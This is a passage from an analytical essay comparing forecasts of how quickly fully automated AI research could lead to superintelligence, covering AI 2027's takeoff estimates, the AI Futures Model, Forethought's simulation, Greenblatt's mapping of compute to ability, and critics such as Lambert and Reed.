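Forecasters can also estimate how long an explosion would take without assuming a growth law or a ceiling. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) list a series of AI milestones and estimate how long human researchers would need to get from each one to the next with a fixed stock of chips and no help from AI. They then divide that time by how many times faster AI would make the research. Their median estimate for the whole series, from an AI that can do all of a company's coding to superintelligence, is about a year.

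This forecast is a supplement to AI 2027 and calls the interval the "takeoff". It assumes that the first milestone arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario. If that milestone came later, every date after it would move too, but the takeoff could still last a year.

### The milestones of AI 2027

A superhuman coder does the coding in AI research as well as a company's best engineer and 30 times as fast. The company can use 5% of its compute to run 30 copies for every human researcher, but humans still choose most of the experiments. A superhuman researcher does the best researcher's whole job, at the same speed and in the same numbers as the superhuman coder. A superintelligent researcher is better than the best human researcher by twice the gap between that human and the company's median researcher. A superintelligence is better than the best humans by a similar margin at every kind of mental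 work.

| Milestone | Median date (80% range) | Research speed-up | Human-only time to the next | Simulated time to the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 4 years (15% chance of none) | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman researcher | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent researcher | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
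| Superintelligence | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 | | |

The speed-up of 5 is small because coding is only part of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect coding to go about 100 times faster, and researchers would then mostly wait for experiments and decide what to try next. But a company that could produce code so easily could also concentrate its chips on the most urgent project, run smaller experiments, catch bugs before they waste compute, and test more in each run. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply their guesses for these gains, make a small deduction because copies of one AI share the same blind spots, and get 5.8, which they lower to 5.

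Kokotajlo and Lifland start their estimate for the superhuman researcher with human researchers who work 30 times as fast and so have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thinking. AI safety researchers had guessed that work would go at 60% of its usual pace with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40%, because work at leading companies needs more compute, and extrapolate to 22% for a thirtieth. Working 30 times as fast at 22% of the pace gives a speedup of about 7. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies this by 3, and making them all as good as the best multiplies it by another 2.5. A deduction for lack of diversity brings the result to 26. Listing gains one by one, as they did for the coder, gave 417, which they thought too high. They acknowledge that this also casts doubt on the coder's 5.

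The last two speed-ups depend on how much better AI could get at choosing experiments. Davidson cites a survey of eight researchers, which was the team's own poll of friends from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They expected a roughly sixfold gain from replacing median researchers with the best, including a factor of 3.25 from better choice of experiments alone. The superintelligent researcher is two of these median-to-best steps above the best human, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so the speed-up rises from 25 to 250. Nobody has data on whether the steps stay this large beyond the human range.

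### From human years to months

Humans alone would need four years to complete the first interval. At a constant speed-up of 5, the work would take almost ten months, and at 25, about two. The simulation raises the speed-up from 5 to 25 over the interval, by the same percentage for each equal share of the work. The first year's worth of human research then takes 2.0 months, the second 1.3, the third 0.9 and the fourth 0.6, for a total of 4.8 months. The published median is slightly lower, at 0.3 years, because in 15% of runs the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. The same calculation gives 3.6 months for the interval that would take humans 19 years, and just under two months for the one that would take them 95.

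The four-year estimate combines guesses about what the coder would still lack. It might only need practice on research tasks, in which case engineers could build the training environments in about two years. If the practice took more compute than the company could afford, or if researchers had to invent a new training method, humans would need about five years.

The 19 years come from a rule about diminishing returns, under which each equal step in ability multiplies the total research required by the same factor. Suppose people have done ten years' worth of research by the time AI matches the company's median researcher, and need five more to match its best. The total has then grown 1.5-fold. The gap between the best researcher and the superintelligent one is twice as large, so the total must grow 1.5-fold twice more, from 15 years to about 34, which takes 19 years. If going from median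 to best took ten years instead of five, the total would have to double twice more, from 20 years to 80, which would take 60 years.

Doubling one guess therefore triples the result. The guess of five years has an 80% range of 1 to 25 years, so the 19-year estimate has a range of 2.3 to 380 years, and the 95-year estimate has a range of 2.4 to a million. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the million is probably too high. They also give 56 years as the upper end of the simulated time for the 19-year interval, but the 380 years and the date of 2034 both imply about six, so a decimal point is probably missing.

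A median of one year is thus compatible with a 10% chance of three months or less and a 10% chance of more than 70 years. The medians of the three simulated intervals add up to nine months, but the median for the whole takeoff is 13 months, because any interval can last far longer than its median and delay everything after it.

Professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch expected a slower takeoff. Their median forecast was 0.55 years for the first interval, from four forecasters, and one year for the second, from three. Yet they thought humans alone could cross the second interval in 11.5 years, compared with 19 in the original forecast, so they must have expected much less help from AI. Dividing their human-only median by their median forecast for the second interval gives an average speed-up of about 12, compared with about 60 in the original forecast.

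In the AI 2027 story, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, four months before the takeoff forecast's median. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland said that the forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones but mostly served to explain the team's reasoning. Changing the pace of the story would have meant rewriting a lot of it.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the team replaced the forecast with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It starts from an automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. This milestone is less demanding than the superhuman coder, which also has to be far faster and cheaper.

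The model separates coding from "research taste", the ability to choose research directions, pick experiments and learn from the results. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but this helps less as compute for running them becomes scarce. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so it can keep speeding up progress even when the number of experiments can't grow. Taste improves as effective compute grows. The team estimated the rate of improvement from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other skills.

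Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates even with no more chips and no further gains in coding if taste improves quickly enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The team calls this a "taste-only singularity". With Lifland's median inputs, each doubling of effective compute improves taste by 0.248 doublings. Acceleration would need more than 0.315, so each doubling of the speed-up takes 20% longer than the one before. Taste alone is enough for acceleration in 38% of his simulations.

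| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |
| Median | 5 years | 2 years |

Kokotajlo's own median is a year and a half. The stock of chips grows in the model, so these figures are not for software alone. Lifland shortens the interval further because AI could also speed up the design and production of chips, which the model leaves out. He also expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to move to research that needs fewer experiments. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on how long the takeoff lasts than on when the automated coder arrives. In December 2025 he expected little evidence about the takeoff's length to appear within a year, and thought that arguments about how to model it mattered more.

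The predicted arrival dates have moved much more than the predicted time between milestones. Between AI 2027 and the new model, the predicted date of the superhuman coder at median inputs moved from January 2027 to December 2031. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for an AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the time between the two milestones hardly changed. Minor adjustments made Kokotajlo's predicted takeoff slightly faster.

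METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts the arrival date but not the interval. It treats coding and research taste as one skill, so its results stop at full automation. But the date and the interval may be related. In the AI Futures Model, runs in which coding is automated early also tend to have faster takeoffs, since some of the same inputs drive both. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right, because a later takeoff would start with far more chips already installed.

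The August revision changed the interval. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made the model simulate the training of each new system. Previously, a company in the model could benefit from a better algorithm without retraining anything. The change makes the takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. After seeing unpublished results from the evaluation group P-Zero Research, Lifland also raised by about a tenth his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, which has the opposite effect.

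Brendan Halstead adjusted the shortest and longest times in his forecast of the interval between the automated coder and AI at the level of top experts. He set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the runs to allow for unforeseen delays, and capped most runs at two, five or ten years because AI would eventually speed up chip production. All three authors now forecast what would happen if companies went as fast as technically possible, so a government slowdown would make the actual interval longer.

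### Tasks that stay slow

Critics of the short intervals often appeal to Amdahl's law. If a tenth of the work is not sped up, the whole can speed up at most tenfold, so a 25-fold or 250-fold speed-up is impossible.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the amount of slow work isn't fixed. Suppose setting up experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up at all. If AI chooses experiments so well that researchers learn three times as much from each one, the company needs only a third as many, and the pace of progress can still more than double. The same improvement would raise the limit in the critics' example from 10 to 30. Kokotajlo and Lifland also expect synthetic data to reduce the time spent collecting data from people, which is a slow task that critics often cite as an example.

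This answers the objection for work that better judgement can reduce, but some steps, most clearly training, have to happen at least once for every new system. The forecast allows less than two months from the superintelligent researcher to superintelligence, while Forethought estimates that training a leading model takes about three months. Better software could shorten training, but the original forecast didn't model training time separately, an omission that the August revision corrected.

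Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts that AI will take over the rest of the research so quickly. He argues in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that speed-ups of 100 times or more would be possible only if coding and inefficient use of compute were the only limits on research. But he says researchers make progress by looking through data, building intuitions and acting on hunches. While training the model Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of synthetic examples of following instructions also improved the model's mathematics. He calls this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily optimising a score. AI systems are good at optimising scores, but Lambert thinks that more training of this kind might just as easily narrow their abilities as give them scientific judgement.

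He also thinks rising benchmark scores exaggerate progress, because companies train towards the benchmarks and buy practice data that looks almost identical to them. And he doubts that companies short of compute would give AI researchers free use of billions of dollars' worth of it. If AI research really sped itself up, he argues, these companies would already give serving customers a much lower priority.

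Greenblatt replied that AI 2027 already accepts much of this. Its superhuman coder speeds up research only fivefold, which he would lower to threefold, and the larger speed-ups require AI that beats humans at the whole job, including messy data work. He thinks the disagreement is about how many years unaided humans would need to build such an AI. He expects 3 to 10 rather than 30, since the field went from AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, to GPT-4 in about ten years, though with the help of far more compute.

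Putting both sides' numbers into the first interval shows how much depends on this.

| Human-only time from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | Speed-up rises from 5 to 25 | Speed-up rises from 3 to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 5 months | 7 months |
| 10 years | 12 months | 17 months |
| 30 years | 3 years | 4 years |

Lambert doesn't give a number of years, so the bottom row is only one possible reading of his doubts. Even on that reading, the first interval would last only three or four years.

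Greenblatt conceded that the way companies now allocate compute is some evidence that returns to research are modest. But the cost of running AI at a given level of performance was already falling 9- to 40-fold a year, so much faster progress would quickly save more compute than the research used. Companies would also have a stronger reason to invest once AI could do all the work.

Later evidence doesn't settle whether AI will acquire research judgement. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this finding concerns well-specified tasks, where Lambert expected continued gains. In P-Zero's preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. This counts more against his view, but the results also cover only tasks with answers that P-Zero can verify.

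### A forecast of twenty years

*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* gives a much longer forecast. It expects AI to be able to build its own successors between 2028 and 2032, but argues that this need not make progress much faster. Language models produce text at 100 to 1,000 times human speed, but they learn deep new skills only when someone trains the next model, which takes weeks or months. Most of that time is spent on computation, so replacing people with AI saves little time. Smaller models would train faster, but the author thinks they would be too weak to do the research.

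Companies could train faster with more chips, but the essay expects the growth of computing power to slow sharply from about 2032, as chip factories run short of lithography machines and skilled workers. Another thousandfold increase would then have to wait for robots that build factories and more robots:

| Step | Expected dates |
|---|---|
| AI automates the building of new models | 2028–2032 |
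| Robots become useful for most work | 2030–2034 |
| Robot-run industry matches human industry in the computing power it can build | 2034–2039 |
| Ten yearly doublings give about 1,000 times the computing power | 2044–2050 |

At that point, the author expects that inventions which would otherwise have taken centuries will take months, including any still needed for a software intelligence explosion. The essay presents this as an upper limit. In the comments, the author gives a 50% chance that the takeoff happens by 2032, because someone could find the missing invention at any time.

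The weak point is the assumption that the first self-improving systems would be hardly better than humanity at inventing new methods, despite thinking hundreds of times faster. The five researchers Forethought interviewed about a workforce of fast copies all expected some speed-up, and several expected a large one. The last step is also doubtful, because a thousand times as many chips would not make a training run a thousand times shorter if many of its calculations have to happen in sequence. The longer training runs would delay the takeoff beyond 2050, so the upper limit isn't firm. A reader questioned the slowdown, pointing to planned faster chips and to competing manufacturers.

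### How the forecasts compare with Forethought's

A rough calculation from Forethought's simulation puts the probability of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median at about 20%. The estimate depends on a guess that the superintelligent researcher is six years of AI progress beyond full automation.

Another way to compare the two methods is through r. Under Forethought's growth law, r is also the number of times AI's research speed-up doubles each time the total years of human research double. A list of milestones that gives the time humans alone would need to reach each one, and the AI speed-up at each, therefore implies a value of r. The AI Futures Project has calculated this value for AI 2027.

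| Forecast | r | Each doubling of the speed-up, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 2.8 | 36% shorter |
| AI 2027, superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 1.6 | 22% shorter |
| Forethought's median at full automation | 1.2 | 11% shorter |
| AI Futures Model, Lifland's median, taste alone | 0.8 | 20% longer |

AI 2027 forecasts faster progress than Forethought's median run because its r is higher and its superhuman researcher starts with a speed-up of 25 instead of 8. Kokotajlo and Lifland defended the higher r by arguing that Forethought's doubling of r doesn't account enough for new abilities, since an older algorithm may be unable to achieve some results however much compute it uses. They point out that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and never match the best chess programs.

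When the AI Futures Project used data to estimate the improvement in research taste, its r fell below Forethought's. It still puts a 38% probability on a takeoff from superhuman coder to superintelligence as fast as AI 2027's median, but that figure includes the effect of growing compute. When research taste is the only factor counted, only 17% of its simulations accelerate as strongly as AI 2027 did, close to Forethought's 20%.

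## What would each order of magnitude buy in ability?

If software becomes a million times more efficient in the year after full automation, the company can train an AI as good as the old methods would have produced with a million times the compute. Nobody has seen such an AI, so it is hard to tell from the figure alone what it could do. The gain in ability also depends on whether the company uses the extra efficiency to run more copies of its AI, make each copy think faster, or make each copy think better.

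Forethought takes its translation from Greenblatt's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, published by Redwood Research. Greenblatt's median forecast for software progress in that first year is a millionfold gain, if the company goes as fast as it can. He equates this with about five years of AI progress, because he thinks effective compute has been growing about 15-fold a year. At Forethought's rate of tenfold a year, it would be six years.

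### Copies, speed and rank

For each order of magnitude, Greenblatt guesses that a company could get three times as many copies, each thinking 1.25 times as fast and ranking 20 times higher in its profession. An engineer who goes from 1,000th best in the world to 100th best has improved tenfold in rank. Nobody can rank higher than first, so for AI beyond that point he imagines extra Earths. An AI that is tenfold above the best human is as good as the best person on ten Earths. Compounding his three figures gives:

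| Gain in effective compute | Copies | Speed | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3 times | 1.25 times | 20 times |
| 1,000-fold (three years of AI progress) | 27 times | 2 times | 8,000 times |
| 25,000-fold (first year of Forethought's median run) | 130 times | 2.7 times | 500,000 times |
| Millionfold | 730 times | 3.8 times | 64 million times |
| 10-billion-fold (ten years of AI progress) | 59,000 times | 9 times | 10 trillion times |

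Greenblatt starts from 20,000 copies that think 50 times as fast as a human, each about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher. He rounds the 50 down from 60, the product of working around the clock (a factor of 3), faster processing (5), better coordination (2) and adjusting how much compute each step of the work gets (2). He rounds the millionfold row to 1,000 times as many copies, 4 times the speed and a 100-million-fold improvement in rank. The company would then have 20 million copies thinking 200 times as fast as a human, equivalent to 4 billion people.

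Davidson and Houlden apply the same gain to Forethought's starting point. A company with 1,000 researchers begins with 30,000 AIs at 30 times human speed and ends with 30 million at 120 times human speed, fast enough for each AI to do a year of human thinking in three days. Total thinking grows 4,000-fold, from the equivalent of 900,000 people to 3.6 billion.

More efficient training alone doesn't seem enough to produce this mix. By the Chinchilla rule, training that is ten times more efficient makes a model of the same ability only about three times cheaper to run, so tripling the number of copies would use up the whole gain and leave nothing for speed or ability. Greenblatt argues that a company would also benefit from many discoveries that make AI cheaper or faster to run but can't make it more capable. He thinks giving up the extra copies and speed would increase the gain in ability only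 slightly. He calls the mix speculative, and it depends on a steady supply of both kinds of discoveries.

### How far above the top expert?

Davidson and Houlden add that each of the 30 million AIs would surpass the top human expert by about three times the gap between the top and median experts. Forethought again puts that gap at a factor of 1,000 in rank, or three orders of magnitude. Greenblatt's 100-million-fold improvement is eight orders of magnitude, so the ratio is 8/3, or about 2.7.

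The calculation starts from AIs that match top experts, but ASARA by definition matches only the average researcher. Elsewhere, Forethought allows a factor of 100 in rank for the step from ASARA to the best human. Deducting that step leaves the AIs a millionfold above the best human, or two gaps instead of three. That would put them level with AI 2027's superintelligent researcher.

The number of gaps also depends on where the median expert ranks. In one of Greenblatt's examples, the median employee of an AI company would rank about 130,000th in a field of 2 million people, and the company's best few researchers about 7th. Their ranks differ by a factor of almost 20,000, so a 100-million-fold improvement covers less than two such gaps even if the AIs start at the top.

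### How much compute separates people?

Greenblatt prefers to measure ability in standard deviations (SDs), which describe how widely people in a profession are spread around the average. In a field of 2 million, someone one SD above the median ranks about 300,000th, two SDs 50,000th, three SDs 2,700th and four SDs 63rd. Someone five SDs above the median would be slightly better than the best person in the field. He estimates that each order of magnitude of effective compute adds about 1.2 SDs, in addition to the same gains in copies and speed.

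The two measures give similar answers within the human range. Going from the median to the best of 2 million people takes about 4.2 orders of magnitude if each one adds 1.2 SDs, or 4.6 if each one improves rank by a factor of 20. On either measure, AI progress at the recent pace would take more than four years to go from the level of an ordinary professional to that of the best in the field.

The test scores of language models suggest a similar distance, but evidence from Go and from human brains suggests a much smaller one:

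| Evidence | SDs per order of magnitude | Orders of magnitude from the median to the best of 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, on exams | about 1 | 5 |
| o1-preview to o1 to o3, in programming and mathematics contests | about 1 | 5 |
| Greenblatt's working figure | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| AlphaGo Zero, at Go | 2–4 | 1.3–2.5 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2–6 | 0.8–2.5 |
| Davidson and Houlden's guess of 30 IQ points per doubling | 6.6 | 0.8 |

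The exam figure compares GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores with those of human candidates. GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 by between 0.5 SDs (on the SAT, a university entrance test) and 1.9 SDs (on a calculus exam), and Greenblatt estimates that it had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. Among OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 scored about one SD higher than o1-preview, and o3 about one SD higher than o1. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt assumes a similar ratio between o1 and o1-preview. Both ratios cover only the compute used for reinforcement learning, so he thinks one SD per tenfold increase is a mild underestimate.

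DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from about the level of the 1,000th-best human to somewhat better than the best. That is a gain of roughly 1.9 SDs for less than three times the compute, or about 4 SDs per order of magnitude of compute. But progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, and the program's final version apparently needed more compute to reach the same levels.

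The brain estimate starts from the observation that people whose brains are one SD larger, or about 12% by volume, have IQs about 0.3 SDs higher on average. A tenfold increase in size is about 20 successive increases of 12%, which would add about 6 SDs of IQ. If a brain ten times larger is instead like a network with ten times the parameters and ten times the data, it corresponds to a hundredfold increase in training compute, and the estimate falls to 3 SDs per tenfold increase in compute. People with larger brains may also be more intelligent for other reasons, such as fewer harmful mutations.

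Greenblatt puts most weight on the past trend in AI models because he expects automated research to continue it at first. He raised his estimate slightly above 1 because of the other evidence, and he expects AI to move closer to the brain's figure as it improves.

His estimate conflicts with one that Davidson and Houlden use for the ceiling. They treat a gain of 100 IQ points as equivalent to ten times the computation, but at 1.2 SDs per order of magnitude it would be equivalent to more than five orders. (Greenblatt acknowledges that SDs of IQ in the whole population and SDs of skill in a profession are slightly different units.) If he is right, the ceiling could be several orders of magnitude further away than Forethought estimates, but each order would also add less ability. So forecasters can disagree about the number of orders of magnitude and still expect similarly capable AI at the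 end.

### Better researchers or more of them?

Forethought's simulation doesn't distinguish better AI from more AI, so it needs a rate for converting one into the other. When estimating r, Davidson and Houlden counted each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of the number of AI copies. They gave more weight to an estimate of 1.7 doublings from small experiments than to one of 2.5 from studies of human productivity.

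The differences between the three values compound. A model trained with ten times the effective compute is equivalent to 50 times as many copies if the value is 1.7, 100 times as many if it is 2, and over 300 times as many if it is 2.5. After a millionfold gain, the results for the highest and lowest values differ by a factor of about 60,000. The effect on the pace of research is smaller because extra copies have sharply diminishing returns. With a parallel-labour exponent of 0.3, a tenfold gain makes research 3.2, 4 or 5.6 times faster.

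Davidson later checked the factor of 4 against other people's estimates. One, from the AI 2027 team's survey, was that replacing median researchers with the best would give a roughly sixfold gain. By Greenblatt's figures, a thousandfold improvement in rank takes 2.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute, so the sixfold gain works out to a factor of only 2.2 per order of magnitude. Davidson called this a fairly big discrepancy and thought he might have given too much weight to ability.

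Including the other gains in Greenblatt's mix shrinks the discrepancy. At an exponent of 0.3, a 2.2-fold increase in pace is equivalent to having about 14 times as many copies. Each order of magnitude also brings three times the copies and 1.25 times the speed, so the combined gain is equivalent to about 53 times as many copies, an exchange rate of 1.7. This matches the small experiments, but it depends on a survey of eight people, Greenblatt's guess about rank and Forethought's guess about the exponent.

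Two other sources provide less evidence than they seem to. A comment in an online discussion involving the forum user deep also gives a rate of about 2, up from an earlier assumption of 1, but the increase follows an argument of Davidson's, so it isn't independent evidence. Epoch AI's *trading off compute in training and inference* gives an example from code generation where a model making many attempts at a problem matches one trained with ten times the compute. The extra attempts take about 30 times as much compute, which implies a rate of 1.5. But many attempts only help if there is a way to identify a correct one.

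Epoch AI also gives an example of the reverse trade, in which a developer uses 100 times as much compute in training to get an equally able model that needs a tenth as much compute to run. If both examples held generally, a company whose training became 100 times more efficient could run ten times as many copies of an equally able model. Or it could train a better model, which the old one could match only by using 1,000 times as much compute for its answers. Davidson expects most of the progress in an explosion to come from better thinking, and these figures suggest why a company would prefer that to running more copies.

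### Past model generations

A simpler translation compares the gains with past AI progress instead of human abilities. Davidson and Houlden point out that AI took three years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and another three to get from there to o3. An explosion that fits three years of AI progress into one would bring one more step of that size, starting from systems that already match human experts in AI research. A millionfold gain, equivalent to six years of progress, would bring two such steps.

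This is useful because people have used these models and know roughly how they differ. But both steps took place below the level of top experts, where AI could still learn from what people had already written. They also included growth in compute, which software improvements would have to replace.

Greenblatt combines this approach with the human scale. Suppose AI took two years to close the gap between an AI company's median employee and its best few researchers, and the first year of full automation brought five years of progress. AI would advance by another 2.5 gaps of that size in that year. At about 3 SDs per gap, the gain would be 7.5 SDs, close to the 7.2 he gets from a millionfold gain.

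The two years are assumed for the example, so the agreement isn't evidence. In another of Greenblatt's examples, AI crosses the gap in one year, but research is already going three times faster than it used to. The gap then represents three years of normal progress, and five years would cover only 1.7 gaps, or about 5 SDs. Greenblatt thinks this could become the best method once AI has crossed the gap and researchers can measure how long it took.

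### Beyond the best human

Greenblatt's two measures, standard deviations (SDs) and rank, give very different results above the human range. His AIs start half an SD below the best human at AI research, or one SD below in other fields, and a millionfold gain raises them by 7.2 SDs. They end up at least 6 SDs above the best human, or 11 above the median of a field of 2 million people. If ability followed a normal distribution that far out, finding a person that good would take about 10²¹ Earths. By rank, the same gain produces AIs as good as the best person on one to ten million Earths.

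Greenblatt uses both numbers to extrapolate beyond possible people, since he thinks human variation probably ends at 7 to 9 SDs above the median. He thinks the rank measure is too pessimistic beyond the human range, and his example is again Go. The best program that developers could now train with 10²⁵ FLOP might be three to eight orders of magnitude beyond the first one to beat the best human, and he thinks it would easily beat the best player on a billion Earths. At a factor of 20 for each order of magnitude, matching that player would take almost seven orders of magnitude. That is within his range, so the example counts against the rank measure only if the true distance is shorter or the program is much better than that player.

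Go is also an unusually favourable case, because a program can play itself millions of times and the rules determine who won each game. In most kinds of research, nobody can score an idea so easily, and human experts can't reliably judge the work of an AI that has surpassed them.

More ability might also stop being useful. The best AI researchers achieve much more than the median ones, so Greenblatt doesn't expect the returns to disappear at the human limit. But 6 SDs above the best human is further than the distance from the median to the best, and he thinks steep diminishing returns could set in just beyond the human range. Davidson accepts one reason to expect the opposite, which is that the first mind able to solve a harder class of problems finds all of them unsolved, including the easy ones. He suggests testing this by checking whether the gap between the best researcher and the tenth-best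 is larger than the gaps further down would predict.

Forethought's simulation assumes that each doubling of effective compute improves AI by as much as the last, so it doesn't help decide between these possibilities. Davidson and Houlden call this assumption arguably aggressive because good training data might take compute to produce, but they add that new designs could make each doubling improve AI by more.

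Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained by the old methods with a million times the compute would have 1,000 times as many parameters and learn from 1,000 times as much data. The company in the forecast has neither that much data nor the chips to process it, so its software would have to make up the difference by getting far more out of each piece of data or by creating much better data. No existing text shows how to think better than the best human, so for abilities beyond that level, AI would have to produce its own examples and have some way of telling which are good.

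### Would the gains reach beyond AI research?

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) thinks automated researchers would lack a reliable way to tell good work from bad in most fields outside their own. He doubts that AIs in a data centre, largely cut off from the economy, would work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease or run a large company. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed expects isolated AIs to score better and better on benchmarks without becoming much better at the work those benchmarks are meant to measure.

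Reed thinks AI gets good at what it can practise, which would explain why a model can pass a bar exam without being close to practising law. Companies now build many practice environments one at a time. At Mechanize, which sells them, an engineer may spend a week building an environment to fix a single failure in a leading model. If training on such tasks taught general skills, Reed would expect the companies to have shown it by now.

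Reed argues that algorithms that learn more from less data would not help with most tasks, because the relevant data doesn't exist at all. Programming is the exception, because the code on the internet is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work step by step. There is no public archive of how people negotiate, for instance. Reed compares training on descriptions and advice to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

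Reed also doubts that simulations could fill the gap. AIs that don't yet understand a task can't tell whether their simulation of it is any good. Even in programming, human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a standard test. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, Reed also argues that some information comes into existence only when people act. Customers show what they want by what they buy, so no simulation could predict how they will respond to a new product.

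A stronger reply is that AI wouldn't need to master every job in advance if it could learn new ones as quickly as a talented person. Reed considers this too, but thinks researchers couldn't tell a good general learning method from a bad one without testing them on a varied set of real problems.

This is the weakest step in Reed's argument. Researchers can test a learning method on any problem that is new to the AI and has an answer they can check. They could hold back whole areas of mathematics or programming from training, use scientific results that the AI hasn't seen, or invent games with unfamiliar rules. Success on these tests wouldn't guarantee that the method would work in a hospital or a boardroom, but people also learn jobs that didn't exist when their brains evolved. Reed's examples include two board games, Dominion and Twilight Imperium, in which reading strategy advice doesn't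 make anyone a good player. AIs could play both games against each other as often as researchers wanted.

Greenblatt had already answered a similar objection in his reply to Lambert's Interconnects essay. He expects superhuman AI researchers to work out how to train AI for real-world tasks, even if humans would have taken a long time to do so. He also thinks many of today's abilities come from AI applying what it has learned to fairly different problems. For AI research itself, companies can measure success directly, for example by checking whether an idea improved a small model or whether an AI correctly predicted the result of a training run.

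That last point limits what Reed's argument can show about the size of an explosion. The feedback loop only needs AI to get better at AI research, where a company can test whether a new method trains a model with less compute. Software could therefore gain six orders of magnitude even if Reed is right. Each one would then add a great deal of ability in programming and AI research, but much less in medicine or politics until companies put the AI to work there.

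How long this would hold AI back depends on the job. If tasks are short and copies can share what they learn, 10,000 copies working for one day collect 27 years of experience. If the results take years to appear, as with a new drug or a company's strategy, extra copies and faster thinking help much less. Employers would also have to let the AIs into their workplaces and agree to share the data, which Reed expects to be slow and expensive. He accepts that a company could instead build its own factories and record its workers, but progress would then depend just as much on the pace of the physical economy.

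METR (2026) finds that AI has so far accelerated discovery in some fields more than others, with especially fast growth in the discovery of software vulnerabilities. It also finds it somewhat puzzling that overall progress has not accelerated significantly. We would expect the fast growth from Reed's argument, since a program can usually check whether an attack on other software works. But METR also suggests that people may simply have spent far more on AI for finding vulnerabilities than for other kinds of discovery. If so, other fields could speed up once someone pays for it, even if the problem of feedback remains unsolved.

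## Which assumptions change the forecasts most?

The returns to software research, r, change the forecasts more than any other input. With the other inputs at their medians, moving r from the bottom to the top of Forethought's range raises the maximum AI progress in a single year from one year's worth to eleven years' worth. The initial speed-up has the next largest effect on this measure. The distance to the ceiling matters a great deal if r is high, but little otherwise. Some changes to the equations matter as much as changes to the inputs.

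### Moving one input at a time

The table shows how Forethought's median run changes when each input in turn is set to the lowest and highest values in its range. "Total gain" is the AI progress from software before the pace of software progress falls back to its level before full automation, and the next column gives the time that takes. The peak pace is a multiple of the pace before full automation.

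| Input changed | Most AI progress in one year | Total gain | Time for the total gain | Peak pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all medians) | 4.4 years | 6.1 years | 2.4 years | 11 times |
| Initial speed-up of 2 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 4.6 years | 3 |
| Initial speed-up of 32 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 1.3 years | 43 |
| r of 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 7 months | 8 |
| r of 3.6 | 11 | 11 | 3 months | 7,000 |
| p of 0.15 | 4.3 | 7.2 | 3.1 years | 9 |
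| p of 0.6 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 1.7 years | 14 |
| Ceiling 6 years away | 3.4 | 3.9 | 1.6 years | 9 |
| Ceiling 16 years away | 5.2 | 8.1 | 3.0 years | 12 |

(At r = 0.4, the one-year figure is larger than the total because the year includes five months after the loop has faded.)

The initial speed-up mostly affects timing. Raising it from 2 to 32 multiplies the best year's progress by five but increases the total gain by less than half. Each doubling of the speed-up halves the time needed for a given gain, as in Davidson and Houlden's own runs at 2, 8 and 32. The time in the table falls by less because a faster run also makes more progress before it drops back to the old pace.

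The ceiling has roughly the opposite effect. Moving it from 6 to 16 years away doubles the total gain but also nearly doubles the time it takes, so the gain in the best year and the peak pace hardly change.

The parallel-labour exponent, p, has little effect on the best year. A higher p reduces the total gain in the median run, because r drops below 1 after only 15 doublings of software, and from then on a higher p makes progress slow faster.

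Only r greatly changes all the forecasts, because a higher r makes progress accelerate faster and for longer. Nobody should take the peak of 7,000 literally, since it would mean software doubling every 19 minutes.

The results also depend on the fixed assumption that software contributed half of recent AI progress. If its share had been a third, three years of AI progress would equal 36 doublings of software instead of 24. With the same simulated software progress, the median run would take just over twelve months to reach 36 doublings, compared with seven months to reach 24, and would narrowly fail Forethought's test.

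### A distant ceiling matters only if returns are high

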